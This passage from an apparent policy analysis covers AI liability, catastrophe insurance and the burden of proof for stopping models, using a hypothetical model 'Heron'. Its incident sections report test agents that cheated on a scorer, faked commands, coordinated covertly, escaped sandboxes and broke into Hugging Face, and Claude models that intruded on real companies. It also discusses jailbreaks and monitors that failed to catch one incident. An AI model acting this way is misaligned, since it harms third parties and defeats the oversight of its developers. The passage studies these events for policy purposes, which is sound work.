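The effect of the presumption for complex cases depends on what "likely" means, which the directive leaves largely to national courts. If judges interpret it as more than 50%, a patient who can show only a 33% probability will be no better off than under the ordinary US standard. European judges may be more flexible about evidence, though. In a 2017 case about a hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis, the EU's highest court allowed national judges to infer a link from circumstantial evidence, such as timing and the lack of a family history, even though medical research had neither confirmed nor ruled out a link.

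The directive also helps with long supply chains. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, a local victim has a fairly clear claim against the company that deployed it, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, and a victim can sue an importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would include some of the models that criminals use. A court also can't order disclosure from an unidentified developer.

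Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, mainly injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The patient could use it, but the hospital could not recover the cost of cancelled operations. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some claims like the hospital's. It covered fault-based lawsuits under national law, and would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output.

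Even with that presumption, the claimant would still have had to prove that the system's output caused the damage. The hospital would have had to show that the gang could not have broken in without Heron's help. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital would therefore have to rely on its own country's ordinary negligence law, and the rules on disclosure and proof vary between member states.

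## Can the law wait for harm, and could anyone pay for it?

Easier rules of proof help only after somebody has been hurt, and victims are compensated only if the developer can pay. A government that relies on liability or incident reports is therefore betting that small accidents will come before any disaster. If it relies on liability, it is also betting that whoever causes the disaster can pay for the damage. Events in the summer of 2026 were good evidence for the first bet. The second depends on how large the worst losses could be, which nobody knows.

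### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents with reduced safeguards, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared tool for installing software. They then used flaws in that tool to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

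METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They already had a way to work out the answers to their tasks, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. At Hugging Face, they were mainly looking for information on how the scorer worked. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked commands, which agents had used to test ways of fooling the scorer.

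The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days on site, could not question the main model and had to let AI agents do much of the reading.

The known harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no sign of tampering with public models. But the incident showed that agents could cooperate without permission and get around their developer's controls. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused some training and extended its monitoring. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

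Officials responded mostly with questions and proposals:

- The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).
- A White House adviser received a briefing, and a Democrat and a Republican proposed an "AI Kill" switch bill, according to a news report carried by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.
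- A letter from Rep. Casar's office called for hearings and a full investigation. A second letter rejected OpenAI's reply as insufficient because the company had not released its logs.
- California sued OpenAI in November.

The White House was also working on a framework with AI companies, but the version it showed them in August had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Congress has still not passed a law in response.

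### The intrusions during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three intrusions in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it found a fourth in August. In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in a test environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

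| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access; Anthropic has studied this case least |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of company data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 systems ran it; the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
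| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access; it stopped when it realised the target was real |

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed a break-in. A company can't sue over a break-in it doesn't know about, so the threat of a lawsuit would not have revealed these cases. They became known because one developer disclosed an accident and another then checked its logs. The fourth intrusion happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months.

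Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Under a 72-hour reporting rule, regulators would probably have received only the first explanation, so such a rule would also need to require companies to correct early reports.

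Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests, added new ones for this behaviour and agreed to give METR wide access for an investigation. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed another case, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### When a warning is not enough

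These incidents support waiting for some harm before imposing strict rules. As far as is known, they did little damage, and both companies changed their practices within weeks.

But a warning is most useful if the later danger resembles it. The Hugging Face break-in is useful evidence about agents that cheat on tests, but it provides very little about whether a terrorist could use a model to make a virus. OpenAI cautions that "future incidents may not resemble this one". Even an incident that closely resembles an earlier one can be hard to detect. When Anthropic tried its new offline monitors on the three incidents it had reported in July, they missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

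Later warnings may also be harder to interpret. The agents that faked commands in July were trying to fool a scorer, but the same methods could mislead a human investigator. Agents that set out to deceive people might leave much less evidence.

A warning must also come early enough for people to act on it. One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Something similar happened before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1977, a valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency cooling water too soon, as happened later at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send out new instructions, but they never reached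 the operators in Pennsylvania.

Legislation is slower still. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% a year until a new rule takes effect. The chance of a disaster before the rule arrives is about 1% if it takes three months and about 10% if it takes two years, or higher if models become more dangerous while legislators debate. Even if Congress passed the draft SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would begin in July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face break-in. That delay is a good reason for a law that otherwise relies on warnings to include emergency powers, as the draft does.

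### Why a poor developer takes too little care

Liability can work before any harm occurs, because a developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. It has much less reason if it is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. In Shavell's model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident as if it would cost only $30,000.

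Suppose a safety programme for Heron costs $4 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It reduces expected harm by $10 million, so the developer should adopt it. Under strict liability, a developer with less than $1 billion in assets expects to lose 2% of them without the programme and 1% with it. The programme therefore pays for itself only if the developer has more than $400 million.

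Under negligence, a developer that adopts the programme has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. It avoids the whole 2%, so $200 million is enough. A developer with $300 million would adopt the programme under negligence but not under strict liability. Negligence therefore has an advantage when developers are short of money, but this depends on courts recognising the programme as reasonable care, which is difficult with a new technology.

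Shavell's model also covers the decision whether to take part in a risky activity at all. In his example, an electric company with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company might build it even if the expected harm exceeded the benefits, because most of that harm would fall on other people. A small developer could make the same mistake when deciding whether to release Heron.

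### From Character.AI to Alphabet

A developer can receive a great deal of money and have little left by the time injured people make their claims. Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued, is a recent example. It filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on October 12, 2026, to sell most or all of its assets, according to a court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, and that Google had paid $2.7 billion to license its technology two years before the filing.

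Character.ai named a winning bidder for its chatbot service on December 2 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

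State investigations and private lawsuits over harm to children were still pending. The bankruptcy limits what the plaintiffs can recover, though it doesn't prove that lawsuits ruined the company. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with collateral and the costs of the case are normally paid before people with injury claims. If $40 million remained for $200 million of valid claims, each person would receive 20 cents on the dollar. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take the business free of most older claims, so the chatbot can continue under an owner that owes the earlier victims nothing.

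The largest developers could pay far more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had assets worth $325 billion more than its debts at the end of 2024, about 6,000 times the two bids for Character.AI. BP, another large company, survived the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which had cost it about $65 billion by 2018.

If Heron belonged to Alphabet, the company could easily pay the damages from a $100 million attack on a hospital, so the judgment-proof problem would not weaken its reason to take care. But a pandemic that cost $10 trillion would be about 30 times what Alphabet had. A high share price would not make up the difference, because it largely reflects expected profits, and a disaster would probably destroy many of them.

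### The part of the loss nobody could pay

Liability is weaker when more of the expected harm comes from losses too large for anyone to pay. Researchers often describe large losses with a Pareto distribution, in which small losses are common and very large ones are rare but possible. The chance that a loss exceeds *x* is *(m/x)^a*, where *m* is the smallest loss counted. A lower exponent *a* means that more of the total comes from extreme losses.

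Suppose a developer can pay up to *c*. The average amount above that limit, counted over all incidents, is *c(m/c)^a / (a − 1)*, and the average loss is *am / (a − 1)*. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of expected loss that the developer could not pay:

*(m/c)^(a − 1) / a*

This works only if *a* is above 1. The table uses a minimum loss of $1 million and two invented exponents.

| | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 1.1 |
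|---|---|---|
| Average loss per incident | $6 million | $11 million |
| Chance that an incident costs over $100 billion | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 316,000 |
| Share of expected loss above $100 million | 33% | 57% |
| Share of expected loss above $100 billion | 8% | 29% |

A developer that can pay $100 billion would bear nearly the full expected cost of its accidents if the exponent is 1.2, but would avoid more than a quarter of that cost if it is 1.1. A developer that can pay $100 million would avoid a third to more than half, depending on the exponent.

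A few incidents can't show which exponent is right. If 20 incidents gave an estimate of 1.2, the 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8. Hardly any of the expected loss would be above $100 billion if the exponent were 1.8, but the average loss would be infinite if it were 1 or below. Researchers would need about 1,000 incidents, all from models with similar risks, to have an 80% chance of telling 1.1 from 1.2, and the models would have changed by the time they had collected that many.

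Real losses can't be infinite. If no incident could cost more than $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the shares above $100 billion would fall to 6% and 17%, still a difference of almost three times.

### What insurers need to know

Insurance could in principle supply the money a developer lacks. An insurer has to estimate how often accidents will happen and how much they will cost, and it charges extra for uncertainty and for the capital it must keep available.

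Limiting the payout makes pricing much easier. In the Pareto example, the average loss almost doubles when the exponent falls from 1.2 to 1.1. But if the policy pays at most $100 million per incident, the expected payout rises only from $4.0 million to $4.7 million. The insurer can therefore set a reasonable price without settling the argument about catastrophe, because the policy doesn't cover losses above the cap.

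The insurer also needs to know whether its customers will have accidents at the same time. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the accidents are independent, it will pay about $100 million in a typical year and rarely more than $160 million. If all the companies use Heron and a single flaw would cause all their losses at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.

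A long record of accidents helps insurers, but they have sometimes offered cover without one. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, commercial nuclear power was so new that insurers had almost no accidents to study. They pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover per reactor, the government added $500 million, and the law capped liability at the total. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed the next year to share the largest losses. In both cases, private insurers took a limited part of the risk and the government took part of the rest.

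### When insurance can regulate developers

A developer that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium covering losses that other people would otherwise bear. In his model, injurers who don't mind risk never buy cover, and cautious ones buy it only if their assets are above a certain level. Developers will therefore usually insure against disasters that exceed their assets only if a law requires it.

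Suppose a law made the Heron developer with $300 million buy $1 billion of cover. A fair premium would be $20 million without the $4 million safety programme and $10 million with it, so the developer would adopt the programme and save a net $6 million. This works only if the insurer can check that the programme exists and is effective. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the developer saves nothing by being careful. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care "moral hazard", and it could leave the public less safe than if the developer had no insurance.

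In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurers reduce harm overall when their loss prevention outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can pay for safety research, inspect the companies they cover, set conditions, charge less for safer practices and make companies bear part of each loss. But they have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged box-checking or hiding information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because a company's own customers already give it a reason to avoid ordinary product failures.

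Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement for major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. A single insurer could also reject weak safety measures without losing business to a cheaper rival. The law would bar a developer from relying on an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though according to the paper, the company did not fund the research.

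The nuclear industry offers some evidence that a mutual could work. US operators own one that insures their plants against damage, and it takes account of safety ratings from an inspection body that the industry set up after Three Mile Island. But those inspectors examine similar machines with decades of operating records. An insurer for Heron would need access to the model, its safeguard tests and its incident logs, and would have to make a forecast from them, as a licensing authority does. Unlike the authority, the insurer would lose its own money if its forecast was too optimistic.

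An insurer's loss also has a limit. If it pays at most $1 billion, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. It therefore has a strong reason to make accidents less likely, but no financial reason to stop a $1 billion accident from growing.

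## How much proof should it take to stop a model?

An insurer can charge more to cover Heron or refuse to cover it, but usually only a government or a court can force a developer to switch a model off. Officials considering a shutdown are rarely certain that the model is dangerous, so the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof.

### No data, no market

Governments met this problem earlier with chemicals, because companies sold thousands of them before anyone had studied their effects on health. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator. About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that one posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Even to order a company to run tests, the agency first had to find that a chemical might be dangerous, or that large amounts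 of it were reaching people or the environment. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of these chemicals and had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

Even strong evidence of danger has not always been enough for a ban to survive in court. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, which causes lung cancer. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court didn't deny that asbestos was dangerous, but it threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

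The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its hazards, with more data for larger quantities. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

REACH requires companies to supply evidence about their chemicals, but most companies don't have to prove that their chemicals are safe. Lawyers call the duty to supply evidence the burden of production. They distinguish it from the burden of persuasion, which falls on the side that loses if the evidence is inconclusive. For most substances, the authorities must show an unacceptable risk before they restrict one, though companies need permission to use some especially hazardous substances. Congress moved in the same direction in 2016 by making it easier for the EPA to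 order tests and requiring the agency to reach a decision on each new chemical before it goes on sale.

A legislature could divide the burdens for AI the same way. Heron's developer would have to test the model and hand over the results, but the government would have to show that the results justified stopping the model.

### The cost of each mistake

A regulator can make two mistakes: it can stop a safe model or allow a dangerous one. Let *p* be the probability that Heron is dangerous, *S* the cost of stopping it if it is safe, and *A* the cost of allowing it if it is dangerous. The expected cost of stopping Heron is *(1 − p)S*, and the expected cost of allowing it is *pA*. Stopping it is therefore the cheaper choice if

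*p > S / (S + A)*

If stopping a safe model is as bad as allowing a dangerous one, the threshold is 50%, as in an ordinary civil case. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that means a jury should be at least 91% sure before it convicts. John Kaplan set out this reasoning in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Judge Richard Posner used much the same reasoning in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986) to decide when a court should restrain a company before trial.

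Suppose a researcher reports a way round Heron's safeguards, and it will take 20 days to find out whether the weakness is serious or trivial. If it is serious, leaving Heron on the market for those 20 days will cause $400 million of harm on average. If it is trivial, switching Heron off will cost its developer and customers $100 million. Switching Heron off therefore has the lower expected loss when the chance of a serious weakness is above 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. Officials who put that chance at 30% should switch Heron off while they investigate, even though the weakness is probably trivial.

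A permanent ban needs much more proof. Suppose a mistaken ban on Heron would cost $2 billion, while not banning it would cost only $400 million if the weakness were serious, because the developer could repair it within 20 days. The threshold would then be 83%. The same evidence can therefore justify a short pause but not a ban, as long as officials don't keep renewing the pause.

The formula is less helpful for catastrophes. If allowing a dangerous Heron could cost $10 trillion, then under the formula officials should pause it for 20 days whenever the chance of that loss is above one in 100,000. No developer could prove the risk was that low, so officials could justify pausing almost any model.

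*A* should count only the harm that stopping Heron would prevent. If criminals could do the same damage with a rival's model, stopping Heron would achieve little, however serious its weakness. The US government and Anthropic disagreed on this point in June 2026.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The executive order President Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, based on a classified test of hacking ability. The order stated that nothing in its section on the review authorised compulsory licensing or preclearance.

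Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9, well before the 60 days were up. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality, it switched the models off for everyone.

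Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as an unprecedented use of export control laws. Anthropic needed US approval before foreign nationals could use the models, so for those users the directive worked like a licensing requirement. The executive order did not rule this out, because its disclaimer covered only the section on voluntary review. The main export control statute, from 2018, also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a judge would not ordinarily ask whether the Commerce Department had examined the relevant data and explained its choice.

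The department's letter contained no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had provided only verbal evidence of one possible way round Fable 5's safeguards, and a narrow one in Anthropic's view. The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate because it invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

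Administration officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the weakness was. Officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the workaround exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws. The report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which all eight other models that Anthropic names as tested could reproduce.

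Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the findings and said they described "not a jailbreak" but something defenders need (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). She had received the findings from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer. But other people with the report could check Anthropic's comparison by running the same requests on the other models. The officials' more alarming account came without published test results.

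Officials may have had other grounds for concern. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that on June 9 a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute described "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It was unclear whether this influenced the directive. Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, though it expected someone eventually would.

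Anthropic then worked with the government on a new filter. The company says the filter blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure covers only that method, so it doesn't show how Fable 5 would respond to a new one.

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the test supports the decision to lift the controls, but it also makes the decision to impose them harder to defend, because the old safeguards were in use on June 12.

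On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, including more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason was that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. None of the commitments specifies how safe a model has to be.

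### Speed and secrecy

The security argument for acting before the evidence was complete is fairly strong. If the weakness was as serious as officials believed, criminals or foreign intelligence agencies could have exploited it within hours, and nobody can undo a theft of secrets. Publishing the evidence might also have shown attackers how to exploit the weakness.

Officials also say they tried a milder approach first. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had declined a White House request to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix a problem.

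These arguments justify a short pause and keeping the details from the public, but not from Anthropic, which needed them to repair the weakness or show that it was trivial. The pause was also disruptive. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and a British member of parliament complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this worse than formal licensing, despite also opposing drug-style approval for AI. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that an agency working under a statute has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals. In June, nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. A developer can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't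 seen, and an official can use a secret standard to punish a company for other reasons.

That last worry was plausible. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued. This doesn't prove the June directive was retaliation, but written reasons would have made it easier to tell.

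Londoño's argument is stronger on fairness than on the burden on companies. Formal licensing would hold back every new model until an authority approved it, whereas the June directive stopped two models for less than three weeks. But secret standards also affect companies the government hasn't acted against. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might keep more models to themselves and tell the government less about possible weaknesses.

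Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could get it. The first criterion bears on the main issue in the June dispute. But the scale would not settle what score justifies a shutdown, which is a choice about how to weigh the risk of stopping a model unnecessarily against the risk of leaving a dangerous one available.

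### An order first or a judge first

Two proposals from later in 2026 would replace this improvised process with a statute. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model and defend the decision afterwards, while the draft bill that Anthropic circulated would require the government to convince a judge before stopping one.

The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes two kinds of emergency order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Either order can cover development and internal use as well as release.

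Every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a fast hearing within the department, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington. The summary gives no standard of proof for the hearing, but the usual one in formal agency hearings is "more likely than not". Under that standard, the secretary would have to show that a serious risk probably exists, but wouldn't have to show that a disaster is likely. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day for each violation.

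The bill would probably have changed the argument in June. It counts help with cyber weapons as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", so Anthropic could have used its comparison with other models as a defence. The bill would also make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still claim it was using export controls for a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

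Officials would have an option between a shutdown and doing nothing. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the under secretary require one of the largest developers to get an extra outside assessment at any time, for example after an incident. That would give the government more evidence while the model stayed on sale.

Anthropic's draft reverses the order of events by requiring the Commerce Department to petition a federal court first. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would therefore have to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to stop, not just whether the department had acted reasonably. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a single court in Washington would hear these cases and could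 suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is the company's experience in June. A judge would have asked for the government's evidence before millions of people lost access, and Anthropic could have responded with its tests of other models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary who misjudged the danger or disliked the company could still keep a model off the market for 45 days on a preliminary determination. That is more than twice as long as the June controls lasted, although the developer would get written reasons and a hearing.

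The best argument against requiring a judge's approval first is delay. In the earlier example, a serious weakness in Heron causes an average of $20 million of harm a day, and a needless shutdown costs $5 million a day. Suppose a judge takes ten days to decide. If the chance of a serious weakness is 30%, leaving Heron on the market meanwhile costs an average of $60 million and switching it off costs $35 million, so it is better to stop Heron first. If the chance is only 10%, leaving it on costs $20 million and switching it off costs $45 million, so it is better to wait for the judge. This assumes that officials estimate the chance honestly. The less they can be trusted to do so, the more a judge's approval is worth.

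Critics also object to what the judge would have to consider. The draft requires the court to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public (*S* in the formula). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that it doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market (*A*). A judge might consider *A* anyway, since the government has to prove a serious risk, but listing only *S* in the statute could lead judges to give it more weight.

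*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would bar every other agency or official from suspending a model. Hashim adds that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. If the judge in Washington wrongly refused an order, nobody else could suspend the model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on displacing state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Parts of the draft were also unfinished, with several penalties left blank.

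A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set a lower bar than either. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A capability evaluation might be enough to show that a system can cause such harm, but showing that the harm is imminent also requires evidence about safeguards and attackers.

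Congress could let the government act quickly but require an independent judge to review the decision. Under US surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI could let the commerce secretary stop Heron for a week on thin evidence, then require the government to persuade a judge to extend the order. The judge could examine secret evidence in private, as judges already do in some national security cases.

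### A lawsuit to stop development

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to halt development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, citing company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Unlike most plaintiffs, who sue after an injury, they want the court to act before a catastrophe.

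The nonprofits have the burden of proof, but they don't necessarily have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not. Under one test that California courts use, a practice is unfair if its harm outweighs its usefulness, so a judge might count a smaller chance of a very large harm. When deciding on a temporary order before trial, a California judge weighs both the plaintiffs' chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Strength on one can make up for weakness on the other, much as in the formula.

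The plaintiffs may have trouble getting that far. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's main unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The ruling might help the nonprofits, but California courts can decline such a claim if deciding it would mean settling complex economic policy.

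The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a possible danger, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is or which model would cause it. The companies could also argue that a halt would prevent little harm if developers elsewhere carried on. A mistaken halt would do far more harm than the 18-day loss of two models, because it would stop the work of five large developers at once. A court would need better evidence to justify that than to pause a single model while someone checks a reported weakness.

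The table compares what each rule or case demands. The FRONTIER Act's terms are those of the July version.

| Rule or case | Who has to prove it | What they have to prove | To whom | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule for most chemicals | The company, before sale | That it has supplied the required data | The European Chemicals Agency | The file has to be complete |
| US rule for existing chemicals, 1976–2016 | The EPA | An unreasonable risk that milder measures would not control | A federal court, if a company sued | Substantial evidence |
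| Licensing, as in the MONITOR Act | The developer, before release | That the model should have approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Enough to satisfy the regulator |
| Export controls of June 2026 | In practice, Anthropic | That it had dealt with officials' concerns | The Commerce Department | No public standard |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | A departmental hearing and then a court, if the developer objects | A preliminary determination, for up to 45 days |
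| FRONTIER Act, final order | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | The same | A written finding, for up to 90 days at a time |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department | A foreseeable and imminent risk of serious harm | A federal court in Washington, before any suspension | Enough to convince a judge who owes the department no deference |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | The nonprofits | Unfair business practices that justify a halt | A court in San Francisco | More likely than not, for a final order |

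## Which rules produce the evidence that the others lack?

The side that bears the burden of proof has a reason to look for evidence, and the other side may have a reason not to. The EU used its chemicals law to obtain data that US regulators had struggled to get. Rules for AI will have similar effects, so it matters which ones would lead somebody to test Heron, keep a record or hand over a document that outsiders would otherwise never see.

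### Testing first and learning later

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society. Nobody yet knows which, but everyone assigns the same probability, *q*, to its being good. In the first phase the firm pays for tests, and *q* rises or falls with the results. In the second phase the product is on sale, and its use provides information without further testing costs, but a bad product does harm in the meantime.

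The best policy for society sets a threshold of belief for each decision. For Heron, the developer might abandon the project if *q* fell to 20%, release it if *q* reached 90%, and withdraw it after release if *q* fell to 60%. If *q* is 70%, the developer should keep testing Heron if it hasn't been released, but leave it on the market if it has. More tests before release harm nobody, while withdrawing Heron would end its benefits and any chance of learning more from its use.

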